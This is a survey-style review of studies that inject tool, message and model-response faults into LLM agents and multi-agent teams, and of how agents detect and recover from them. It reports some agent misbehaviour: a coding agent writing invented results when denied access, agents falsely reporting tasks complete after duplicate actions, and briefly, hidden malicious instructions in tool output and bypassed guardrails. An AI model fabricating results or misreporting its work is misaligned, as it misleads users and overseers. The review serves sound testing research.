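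Agents got little or no credit for admitting that their tools didn't work. One agent told the user that its map search was unavailable and offered to try another approach, and the grading model gave it 0 on every measure. A polite but useless refusal got the same score, and an invented list of restaurants would have too if the grader had caught it. A test with unsolvable runs needs a separate score for whether the agent honestly told the user what it couldn't do.

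The agents were poor at recognising permanent faults. Iannillo and colleagues read reasoning traces from the planning stack with the larger model and found none that distinguished a permanent error from a transient one. The model usually treated the error as a parameter mistake and retried with a small change, even after access-denied messages. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row. The longest series had 12 retries, and one run with such a series used 52 tool calls and almost 108,000 tokens.

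These wasted calls also inflate the fault count. Once a permanent fault has started, an agent that keeps trying collects more faults without being any worse off. Among completed runs with at least one fault, additional faults made no detectable difference to the score. Runs with at least one fault scored 2.72 on average and those with none scored 6.93, but this isn't a fair comparison because the agent made no tool call at all in 29 of the 55 runs without faults. For permanent faults, it is more useful to report which tools broke and when than how many calls failed.

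### Almost no temporary faults

The injector fired 1,905 faults, but only 9 were transient or intermittent, so the experiment can't show how agents cope with temporary faults. Transient faults were rare because the profile gives them a weight of less than 1 percent. Intermittent faults had a weight of 8 percent but made up only 0.3 percent of the total, or 6 faults.

Part of the reason is the way the researchers set the chance that an intermittent fault strikes. They used the formula

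$$a = d \cdot \frac{N_{\text{intermittent}}}{N_{\text{permanent}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of threads of each kind and $d$ is the chance per call that the fault goes away, which they set to 0.3. For error messages, $a$ is $0.3 \times 669/9{,}075$, or about 0.022. The injector then lets an intermittent fault strike with probability $a$ at each call while it lasts, which is 4.3 calls on average. A run that draws an intermittent error message can therefore expect about 0.1 faults.

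According to an appendix, the formula was meant for a different schedule, in which a tool switches between working and broken phases. But its premise is doubtful under either schedule, because the number of threads about intermittent faults may indicate how common flaky tools are, but not how often a flaky tool fails. If one tool in fourteen is flaky, each flaky tool could still fail on every second call. Half of the runs with active faults also had at most two tool calls, which left little time for a fault to come and go.

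Duration probably explains much of the difference between the three tests:

| Test | How faults arrive | Could another attempt help? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | 17.5% of calls, independently | for 70% of faults | 7.5% and 10% |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 20% of calls, about 2% after automatic retries | for nearly all faults | 0 to 19% |
| Iannillo and colleagues | one draw per run, usually permanent and for all tools | rarely | 60% |

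The tests also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of duration. To do that, a tester would have to run the same agents with the same types of faults and change only how long the faults last.

Reporting the results separately for each fault duration would also make the dispute over the right mix less important. Suppose an agent scores 8 with transient faults and 2 with permanent ones. A company whose records show 90 percent transient faults can expect an average of 7.4 in affected runs, and one with 90 percent permanent faults can expect 2.6. Neither company could calculate its average from a single score for a fixed mix.

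### Model size and agent stack

*Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance*, by Iannillo and colleagues, compares two open models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The larger model did not keep a detectably greater share of its fault-free score. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Since the agents kept only about 0.40 of their score overall, either model could still have a substantial advantage.

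Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1 percent of its runs and the smaller one finished 95.6 percent. About half of this gap was there without faults, and the rest could be chance. In finished runs, the larger model's answers scored higher, 3.68 against 3.26. If unfinished runs count as zero, the larger model averaged about 3.4 and the smaller one about 3.1, so the larger model wasn't worse overall.

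The two models were about equally good at these tasks without faults, so the comparison is between models of different sizes but similar ability. A stronger model also has little chance to show better judgement when all its tools are broken. Temporary faults or a single broken tool would better test whether more capable models recover more often.

The evidence for differences between agent stacks is slightly stronger. Agents built with LangChain, a widely used library, lost 4.26 points under faults. Compared with them, the planning stack lost 0.93 points more, and a stack built with OpenAI's Agents SDK lost 0.84 points more. The 95 percent interval for the planning stack's extra loss runs from 0.01 to 1.86, and the one for OpenAI's stack includes zero. The researchers did not correct for testing several differences at once, and they call the result suggestive.

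The planning stack encountered far more faults per run than the other two, but this difference matters less than it would if the faults were independent, because the first permanent fault caused most of the damage. Another possible explanation for LangChain's lead is that its agents more often answered without using a tool.

### Answers without the tool

An agent that already knows the answer, or believes it does, may never call the tool the tester has broken. Iannillo and colleagues call this tool bypass, and they count a completed run as bypass if the grading model gives it at least 4 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but less than 2 for appropriate use of tools. Their clearest case is the agent that converted all its units from memory.

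With active faults, 27 of the 450 runs met this definition: 14 from LangChain, 9 from OpenAI's stack and 4 from the planning stack. Faults weren't the main cause, since 21 runs met it when the injector passed everything on unchanged and 16 met it with no injector. Only OpenAI's stack had more cases under faults, and that increase, from 3 to 9, could be due to chance.

Runs with little or no appropriate tool use accounted for 5 percent of all points for task fulfilment without faults and 16 percent with them, because faults made the answers in other runs worse. The researchers therefore also calculated a score that counts fulfilment only if the agent got at least 2 for tool use. Faults lowered this score by 63 percent, compared with 58 percent for the original score.

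Even under this stricter score, some answers pass without support from a tool. In one run, the user asked about upcoming AI conferences, and the event search denied the agent access, so the agent relied on its training data instead. The grader gave it 9.4 for completing the task and 9.8 for its use of tools, and the researchers classified the run as unaffected by faults. A model's training data stops at a fixed date, so it's a poor source for upcoming events.

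Iannillo had seen the same behaviour in his earlier study, which gave five simple questions to agents using three OpenAI models. When a tool never responded, the agents still answered correctly in 15 of 45 runs, and they had not called the tool in any of those 15. The newest model did best under faults, largely because it could answer without tools. When the date tool was unreachable, the two older models assumed that the year was 2023 in a question about how long ago someone discovered gravity.

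Bypassing a tool can be the right choice. A model that can convert kilometres to miles correctly doesn't need a tool, and calling one only adds a way to fail. But a test that gives credit for such answers measures what the model remembers. The results by task are consistent with this, since faults lowered the score by 19 percent on the unit-conversion task and by 97 percent on a task that needed current data about video games.

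Leaked answers can also make an agent look robust to tool faults, because an agent that finds the answers doesn't need a working tool. While preparing the final version of their study, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could reach GAIA's correct answers through an input file or through copies of the benchmark on the web. Princeton reports that the team has since removed the answers from the file and blocked the common copies.

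Testers can keep an agent from bypassing the tool by using tasks that can't be completed from memory. In ReliabilityBench, the flights and prices exist only in the test's own database, and the agent passes only if the right booking is there at the end. For questions that ask for information, a tester could have the tool return invented facts, such as the opening hours of a museum that doesn't exist, so that a correct answer shows that the agent used the tool. The invented facts have to be consistent with everything else the agent can look up, or a careful agent may reject them as errors.

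## Errors an agent can read and errors it must infer

To reject an invented fact, an agent must judge the content of a tool's answer. Most of the faults that Gupta and Rabanser and colleagues injected didn't require this, because the tool reported the problem in an error message. If agents cope much worse with faults that produce no error message, such as a wrong exchange rate, a good score on timeouts and error codes is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

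### Four faults in the same tasks

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected visible and silent faults into the same 24 tasks. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which agents operate simulated systems such as file systems, trading accounts and vehicles. Kraishan tested three pairs of models, one pair each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In each pair, one model reasons at length before answering and the other does not.

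Each run with a fault had only one fault, and later calls worked normally. The fault hit the first suitable call after the agent had made about half as many calls as the task has user requests. Because most requests take more than one call, the faults came early. Half of them occurred by the third call, while the reference solutions take about seven calls.

| Fault | What the injector did | Fired | Agent treated the result as a problem | Recovered |
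|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | returned a timeout error | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | removed a tool and reported it unavailable | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Changed schema | rejected the call as if a parameter had a new name | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | returned a wrong value of the right type | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| None | | | 26.8% | 63.3% |

The injector corrupted results by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Two of the faults fired less often because each could fire only when the agent called a particular tool, and some agents never did. Kraishan left out the 226 runs in which the planned fault never fired.

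A language model that wasn't told which runs had faults labelled whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Its labels matched Kraishan's in 86 percent of 92 cases. Agents also reported problems in 26.8 percent of clean runs in which the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault. If false alarms are equally common when there is a fault, agents detected (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or 44 percent, of the silent faults and 88 percent of the visible ones.

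A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs agreed only 63.3 percent of the time, so that is the baseline for recovery under faults. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan describes this as the one fault that no retry can undo, so some of those tasks may have become impossible.

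Silent corruption appears almost harmless in the last column partly because Gupta checks only the final state of the simulated system. The injector changed what the agent read and left the system alone. If a user asks how much fuel is left and the agent repeats a false number, the tank still holds the same amount, so the check counts the run as recovered and misses the harm done by the wrong answer.

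### Twelve faults, five agents

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found an even larger gap. Their software records every tool response in a clean run, then repeats the run with one response changed. They tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each type. These are the average numbers of scenarios passed, out of ten:

| Tool-execution fault | Passed | Data-quality fault | Passed |
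|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 | Outdated value | 5.0 |
| Server error | 9.4 | Two tools contradict each other | 5.2 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | Answer to a different question | 4.6 |
| Changed schema | 10.0 | Empty result | 4.2 |

Agents passed 92 percent of the scenarios on the left and 47.5 percent of those on the right. They also passed 92 percent of the scenarios in the other four types, which were attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In one data-quality scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

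A test made mainly of timeouts and error codes would therefore have overstated these agents' robustness and hidden a large difference between two of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each passed 39 of 40 tool-execution scenarios, but DeepSeek passed 29 of the 40 data-quality scenarios and GPT-4.1 mini passed 15. At the average pass rates above, a test with nine tool-execution faults for every data-quality fault would give an overall score of 88 percent, and an even mix would give 70 percent.

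The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. An agent passes a timeout scenario by admitting that the tool failed, which is easier than spotting an outdated number. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the data-quality scenarios, so they partly chose how hard these would be. They describe the findings as a hypothesis. Kraishan's comparison is better evidence that the gap is real, because timeouts and corruption occurred in the same tasks at about the same point.

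Mazumder and Lia then added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3. It passed ten timeout scenarios instead of three, but only three scenarios with outdated values, down from four. It also passed ten denied-permission scenarios instead of three, probably because the injector changed only one call and the retry received the real response. A real service would normally refuse again. A test like this rewards an agent for retrying when it should have told the user that it lacked permission.

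Small differences in these scores also mean little. Llama passed 77 of 120 scenarios in the agent comparison and 72 in the retry experiment's baseline, although both used the same suite without any safeguard.

### Finding another way to finish

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates a fault's visibility from its duration, which the other two studies did not. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, runs each of 400 tasks once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A temporary fault affects only the first call to a tool, and a permanent one affects every call. In three-quarters of the tasks, the agent can use another tool or sequence of tools instead. The injector breaks whichever option the agent tries first and leaves the others working, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck.

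Recovery means retrying after a temporary fault, switching tools after a permanent one, or stopping if there is no alternative. The average recovery rates for nine models, all of which had received a warning that tools might fail, were:

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

These results confirm that silent faults are harder, but they also qualify the claim that agents handle visible faults well. Agents recovered from fewer than half of the permanent visible faults, although most of the tasks could be finished another way. They did best when a single tool could replace the broken one, and worse when they had to reorganise several steps. These findings partly fill a gap in the work of Iannillo and colleagues, whose injector usually broke every tool at once and so gave agents little chance to replan.

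ToolMaze's warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on tasks with temporary visible faults from 49 to 75.5 percent, close to its 77 percent without faults. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with temporary silent faults from 7 to 43 percent. Kraishan added a line asking two Claude models to check each result briefly, but their detection of silent faults barely changed, going from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. ToolMaze's warning was more specific, since it also explained how to recover. But Zhu and colleagues describe using it only in runs with faults, so their experiments don't show whether it also makes agents distrust correct results.

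An agent can replan without understanding what went wrong. In Kraishan's pairs, the reasoning models changed their next action 10 percentage points more often than their counterparts but noticed the fault 9 points less often. Recovery was about the same for both.

Larger models did better in ToolMaze, though size helped less with faults than with ordinary tasks. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 18 points in success without faults and 5 points in recovery. Part of this difference may come from the silent faults, which nearly all the models handled too badly for any effect of size to be visible.

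### The same error in another form

Agent stacks usually show the model an error as the tool's result, but some present it differently. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the failure the same and changing how it was presented. They moved the error into a note in the user's part of the conversation, added a sentence of advice such as "retrying should work", or deleted the failed call. The software always produced the same output from the same input, so random variation can't explain the differences between presentations.

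Five of the six models in the first study retried a temporarily failed call in at most 37 percent of cases when the error stayed in the tool's result. The same five almost always acted correctly when a note replaced the failed call. In some tests the note included advice, so those tests measure how well a model follows advice rather than how well it diagnoses an error. But moving the error into a note helped five of the six models even without advice.

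The same change was harmful for other models and errors. When a tool denies access, the agent should stop and tell the user. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 95 percent of cases with the usual form, but in 2 percent when a note replaced the failed call. It stopped in 100 percent of cases when the failed call stayed in the conversation and the same note followed in a new user message. Other models gained little from this last form compared with deleting the call, and one did worse.

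Woo and colleagues then built the last form into an inference engine, the software that runs a model, with rules that recognise errors and choose the advice. This raised success on ToolMaze's visible faults by 14 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. The rules gave correct advice for only 30 percent of these errors and wrong advice for 4 percent, so better recognition might raise success further. On Kraishan's tasks, the modified engine made no measurable difference.

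They also gave a coding agent six tasks in which a data service refused access, and ran each task with two models. With the new form, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. With the usual form, it reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other five.

The form of an error can therefore decide the result of a test. On ToolMaze's temporary visible faults, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 3 percent of runs with the usual form and 43 percent with the new one. A specification should include the exact error text, where it appears in the conversation, whether the failed call stays there, and any added advice. It should also name the inference engine. On Kraishan's tasks, three other engines each ended at least 120 runs with errors because they couldn't process one model's tool calls or conversation history. A tester could easily mistake these errors for failures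 to recover.

### A payment without a confirmation

Woo and colleagues caution that advice to retry can be dangerous when a tool changes something. Suppose an agent orders a payment of €200 and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and the confirmation got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so it can't learn from the error message whether the payment went through. It may pay twice if it retries, or leave the bill unpaid if it gives up.

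An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, while sending €200 is not. A payment service can make its payments idempotent by accepting a key, a unique label that the client attaches to the request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the result of the first payment instead of making another.

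In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how well such safeguards work in the software that carries out an agent's actions. He collected 96 responses from two language models, then replayed them while injecting ten types of fault, including crashes and lost responses. No model decided whether to retry, so the results describe only the software. The simulated service kept its own record of what had actually happened.

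The full version of the software records each action before sending it, attaches a key, and after a crash queries the service to find out what happened. The simplest version does none of this.

| Outcome | Full version | Simplest version |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated after a crash or repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 |
| Duplicated after a lost or late response | 0 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Action happened once and the software marked it complete | 175 of 200 | 49 of 200 |

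In 200 trials with a crash before the action, the full version also never reported an action as done when it hadn't happened. In the 25 trials missing from its last figure, the action happened exactly once but the software never marked it complete. The safeguards also slowed the full version, which processed about one-seventh as many actions per second.

The number of duplicates, 66, depends on the mix of actions tested, so it doesn't show how often agents duplicate actions in practice. After a lost or late response, the simplest version duplicated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status, because the service first checked the old status. About a third of the trials were status changes.

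The paper's title refers to a version that kept the keys but no longer checked with the service after a crash to find out what had happened. It duplicated no actions, but it also didn't resend unfinished ones, so all 100 outcomes remained uncertain. Resending them with the same key would have been safe, and would have resolved the uncertainty if the service returned the original result.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, let nine recent models make that decision themselves, in simulated billing, mail and other services. Their instructions were to make every action happen exactly once. When an action had taken effect but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs, because they usually checked the service's records before retrying. When the first request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, they checked too early,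 found nothing, and duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs.

Checking can't solve this problem in general, as Li proves. Suppose that whenever a request gets lost, an agent without a key always completes the task within a time $T$. It must then send a second request within that time. Now suppose the first request isn't lost but takes effect after a delay

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the time before a new action appears in the service's records. Until the agent sends the second request, it sees exactly what it would have seen if the first had been lost. It therefore sends the second request, and both take effect.

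Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With the 90-second delay, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99 percent of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got 84 percent right, and runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes. When every action accepted a key and the software attached it automatically, 94 percent of runs were right, and the average time fell to 1.5 minutes. Without automatic attachment, offering keys for every action still lowered the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 percent across the faults Li tested. Most of the remaining duplicates under late requests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key.

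An agent's own report is a poor way to find duplicates. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A test of uncertain outcomes therefore needs an independent record of what happened, like the ones Li and Xu used.

Real tools often don't give agents the information they need. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. MCP has standard fields for describing a tool's behavior, and many tools have them filled in, but the fields give only rough hints. They can't fully express any of the capabilities that Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary to rule out such failures. Li's results with keys on every action therefore show what better tools would make possible, but agents can't yet rely on having those keys.

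### What an agent can fairly be expected to notice

A timeout at least tells the agent that it doesn't know the outcome. A silent fault may give it no reason to doubt the result, and then missing the fault is not a mistake. How much a tester can fairly expect depends on what else the agent can see:

| Available clue | Example | Fair expectation |
|---|---|---|
| The value is impossible | more fuel than the tank holds | report the problem |
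| It conflicts with an earlier result | an item has vanished from a list | report the conflict or call the tool again |
| A label shows that it doesn't fit | a 2011 census for the current population | say that it is old, or find a newer figure |
| Another tool could check it | a second source of share prices | check before a costly action |
| None | a share price that is 20 percent too high | name the source and don't claim to have verified it |

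Kraishan's 58.8 percent combines cases with and without clues, so it doesn't show how many of the missed faults an agent could have caught. Some of the changed numbers may have been plausible. Better information from the tool can make an undetectable fault detectable. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), which examines tools that mislead even without injected faults, recommends warning agents and users about a tool's known limits.

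An agent could catch every silent fault by flagging every result, so detection rates need to be reported with false alarm rates. Suppose an agent flags 58.8 percent of wrong results and 26.8 percent of correct ones, as in Kraishan's experiment. If one tool result in 100 were silently wrong, only about one warning in 46 would be justified, and users would soon stop reading the warnings.

When an agent can't know whether a result is right, a tester can still judge whether its next step is reasonable in either case. For example, it is reasonable to quote a share price with its source and time, but not to sell the whole portfolio because of one surprising price if the agent could have asked the owner first. In Li's experiment, agents that had no way to check an action asked a human operator in 87 percent of runs where a fault had left the outcome uncertain. They duplicated fewer actions (13 percent)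 than agents that could look at the service's records (about 30 percent). However, the simulated operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes, which most companies couldn't provide.

Testers can check whether a silent fault is detectable by pairing the faulty run with a clean one in which the same value is correct. For example, the tool returns €120 in both runs, but the share costs €100 in the faulty run and €120 in the clean one. If everything else the agent can see is the same, no agent can tell the runs apart, and the fault doesn't belong in a detection score. Li built such pairs for timeouts, where the action had completed in one run but not in the other. The agents' first steps matched in 87 percent of pairs, about as often as in two runs of the same case.

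## Faults in the messages between agents

When several language-model agents share a task, each depends on messages from others whose work it usually can't see. In a small team for writing software, a planner turns the user's request into a plan and sends it to a coder, which writes the program. Larger teams add agents that gather information, check the work or make the final decision.

### One handoff from planner to coder

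Suppose a user wants a program that adds up invoices but leaves out cancelled ones. The planner lists the steps in a message and puts the condition about cancelled invoices at the end. Several things can go wrong on the way to the coder:

| What happens to the message | Possible result |
|---|---|
| It gets lost | The coder waits until its time runs out, or makes up a plan |
| It arrives late | The coder has already given up, or the planner has sent it again |
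| It arrives twice | The coder writes the program again and overwrites a corrected version |
| It arrives after a newer message | The coder follows the outdated plan |
| Its last lines are missing | The coder writes a working program that includes cancelled invoices |

The missing lines can do harm long after the handoff. A tester that sees only the shortened plan checks that the program adds up all the invoices, and the program passes. The team then delivers a wrong total, and no agent receives an error message.

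In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a planner's message to a coder by one second. A two-agent demonstration took 1.3 seconds longer on average. ChatDev, a larger team that designs, writes and tests software, took 59 seconds longer, which the researchers attribute to the delay spreading through later steps.

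The median for ChatDev was only 6.6 seconds, so a minority of runs account for most of the average. A one-second wait changes none of the text the agents read, unless it triggers a timeout. ChatDev's runs can differ in length without any fault, so much of the extra time may be ordinary variation. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much.

### Network faults and message faults

Zhou and colleagues distinguish where a disturbance comes from, what the receiving agent sees and what the team does as a result. Their taxonomy has 29 categories. From the receiver's side, a message can be late, missing, changed in meaning, incomplete or unreadable, repeated, outdated or out of order, or in the wrong format.

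The same network fault can cause different symptoms at the receiver from one run to the next. In 3,600 runs with faults below the message level, 36 percent showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58 percent of cases and as a timeout in 42 percent. Duplicated data packets never produced a duplicated message, but automatic retries did. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text.

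A tester who disturbs only the network learns mostly how a team of agents handles late and missing messages. To learn how the team handles a plausible but altered message, the tester has to edit the message itself.

### A spare path for the evidence

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues injected faults directly into messages and matched each faulty run with a clean one. They used 100 tasks, three models and three team structures, and ran each combination three times. In the Sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, which sends its evidence through a verifier to a decision agent. In the Hierarchical team, a supervisor instructs the worker and checks its evidence. The Flat team is the Sequential team plus a direct path from the worker to the decision agent.

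The Flat structure succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs with faults, compared with 3.3 percent for Sequential and 3.2 percent for Hierarchical. Switching to Flat also rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while changing the model rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

The choice of faults strongly favoured Flat. Five of the six faults affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and the injector left the direct path alone. When the researchers compared the loss of messages at three stages, Flat had an advantage at only one of them:

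| Lost message | Difference in success between Flat and Sequential |
|---|---|
| Request to the worker | at most 0.5 points |
| Observation from a tool or website | at most 0.7 points |
| Evidence from the worker | 66.5 points |

If messages got lost equally often at all three stages, Flat's advantage would shrink to about 22 points. In a smaller test in which corrupted evidence reached the decision agent by every path, Flat failed all 18 runs.

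The most damaging stage for a fault also depends on whether the team can get the lost information again. On website administration tasks, the Sequential and Hierarchical teams often succeeded despite losing an observation, because the worker kept using the website. Of 110 such runs with a DeepSeek model, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. When the worker's evidence was lost instead, none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call, and all failed.

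The type of task mattered just as much. These are Flat's failure rates when the evidence arrived altered or incomplete:

| Tasks | Altered content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Discussion forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Repairing software | 3.1% | 100.0% |

Some of the failures in the last column may have been correct answers. Success on many tasks also required the expected evidence, which the injector removed. In one forum run, the team gave the expected answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing. Requiring evidence makes sense if someone has to verify the answer, but it makes missing content look more harmful than it would if only the answer counted.

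### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team neither rejects the faulty message nor stops at once. By this definition, 20.7 percent of the failures with complete records were silent. That figure excludes about a third of all failures, which lacked complete records. The share of silent failures was 76 percent for incomplete messages and 26 percent for altered ones, but zero for lost evidence and missed deadlines, so the overall figure depends on the mix of faults.

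Most of the failures that Flat's second path prevented were visible. In matched runs, the failure rate fell from 94.6 percent with Sequential to 32.1 percent with Flat, but silent failures fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 percent of runs. About half of Flat's failures were silent.

The study also tested two kinds of protection. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success from 0 to 100 percent under those two faults. Checking the evidence, and fetching it again if something was wrong, raised success from 55.6 to 100 percent for incomplete messages. The two methods rescued entirely different runs, so a team of agents needs both.

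Fetching the evidence again helps only if the second copy is intact. With both protections, the Sequential team succeeded in all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupted, and in none when the replacement was corrupted too.

The protection added little work when nothing was wrong. The team fetched evidence again only after a failed check, so clean runs needed no extra fetches. Fetching evidence again every time would have added two web requests per run (from 11 to 13 for Sequential) without improving success.

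### Faults in the model's own responses

AgentChaos, by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), injects faults one step earlier, into the response that an agent receives from its language model. The agent may then pass the damaged text to the rest of the team. The six basic faults are server errors, timeouts, empty responses, responses cut to 30 percent of their length, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect text or tool calls and can occur once, on every call, on 30 percent of calls or on the first three calls. These combinations and 17 special cases make 65 settings in total.

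The developers tested four teams and one single agent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the teams lost the following numbers of percentage points, averaged over the fault settings:

| Team | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Seed 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (planner, coder and debugger in sequence) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (agents debate the answer) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
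| AutoGen (coder and program runner in a loop) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (agents revise their work repeatedly) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder came last with all four models, but the order of the other teams varied, contrary to the developers' claim that the ranking is identical. EvoMAC lost the least of any team with Claude, but more than every team except MapCoder with each of the other three models. The single agent lost only 0.9 points, but it was tested on a different benchmark, so this result doesn't show that single agents are more robust than teams.

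Shortened responses caused the largest losses. Server errors and timeouts were more drastic but less harmful, because agents usually retried after them. Garbled characters also left the agent with a response, but they reduced performance by less than 7 points. A garbled plan may still contain every step, whereas a plan cut to 30 percent of its length has lost most of them.

MapCoder had the largest losses. According to the AgentChaos package page, its success rate fell by up to 62 points when faults affected every call, 84 points after a single early fault and 86 points when several faults occurred together. A single fault should not do more harm than the same fault on every call, so the 62-point figure is probably an average over several fault types and the 84-point figure is probably the worst individual case.

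### Finding where the team went wrong

An engineer can tell from the wrong invoice total that the team failed, but not how to fix it. If the planner forgot to tell the coder to exclude cancelled invoices, the planner needs better instructions. If that part of its message got lost on the way, the software needs to check that messages are complete. If the coder received the instruction and ignored it, neither change would help. To find out which happened, the engineer has to compare what each agent sent, received and did.

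Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested whether language models can do this from the execution record, which lists the agents' messages, model calls and tool calls with their times and results. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, contains 275 runs. Five agent teams each handled five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults. The researchers removed all signs of the injector before giving the records to the models.

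| Model reading the record | Correct fault type | Correct component | Both correct | Clean runs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 23% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.2% | 27% | 15% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.8% | 31% | 22% | 88% |

Random guessing would find the correct type 9 percent of the time with one guess and 27 percent with three. DeepSeek's model included the correct type among its three guesses in 34 percent of cases. It found 24 of the 25 failed tools, but only one of the 25 bypassed guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests).

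Some of these faults may be impossible to find. If the injector forges a guardrail's approval of a harmless request, the record looks the same as if the approval were real. Other misses seem avoidable. The records showed how often each identical call occurred, yet DeepSeek's model found only two of 25 cases in which an agent kept repeating one. A simple program that counts repeated calls might do better, but the researchers left such programs for later work. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how poorly these models read the records than of how much the records could reveal.

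Providing a clean run of the same input for comparison raised Qwen3-14B's detection of oversized responses by 55 points and of slow tools by 35 points, counting a fault as detected if it was among the model's three guesses. The clean run did not help with corrupted tool results or bypassed guardrails. Testers can easily produce a clean run, but a company investigating a customer's complaint may not have one.

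People can also misjudge where a failure began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed team runs, using AI tools to help label them. Faults often entered before the step human reviewers had marked as decisive. In most runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the team, but no agent used it.

### Can one fault profile rank teams?

Team structure affects robustness. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 types of fault on three team structures and found that structure mattered as much as the model. But the best structure depends on the type of fault. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made some of the agents produce errors, and a flat team structure was one of the two most vulnerable.

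This is consistent with the success of Zhou and colleagues' Flat team, because the two teams have little in common besides the label. The Flat team did well because it had a second path for the worker's evidence. If the worker is wrong, both paths carry the same mistake. Results also differ for debate teams. Introducing errors sometimes improved MAD's results in the 2024 study, while AgentChaos lowered MAD's success by 18 to 24 points.

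Larger teams may also face more faults under the same fault profile, as longer tasks do. *MA-Mesh* (2026) describes a test that can stop an agent, corrupt its instructions or corrupt its messages. The test draws each fault independently for every agent, so each additional agent raises the expected number of faults.

A test with one fault profile can show which team copes better in a workplace with similar faults, but it can't rank the teams in general. A fairer test would lose one message and alter one message at each handoff, including those on spare paths, and report every result separately. A company could then weight the results by where its own messages fail. If it mostly loses requests to workers, the experiments by Zhou and colleagues give it no reason to prefer Flat to Sequential.

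## Failures that occur with nothing injected

A team of agents can deliver the wrong result even when every message arrives on time and intact. A robot with working cameras can reach for the wrong object, and an agent with working tools can break into a company unrelated to its task. For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind. A fault test may still reveal some of these failures if the injected fault, delay or shortage happens to trigger the same weakness.

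### Policies that hardly need their instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO's tabletop tasks while changing one condition at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change tested. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1 to 81.5 percent.

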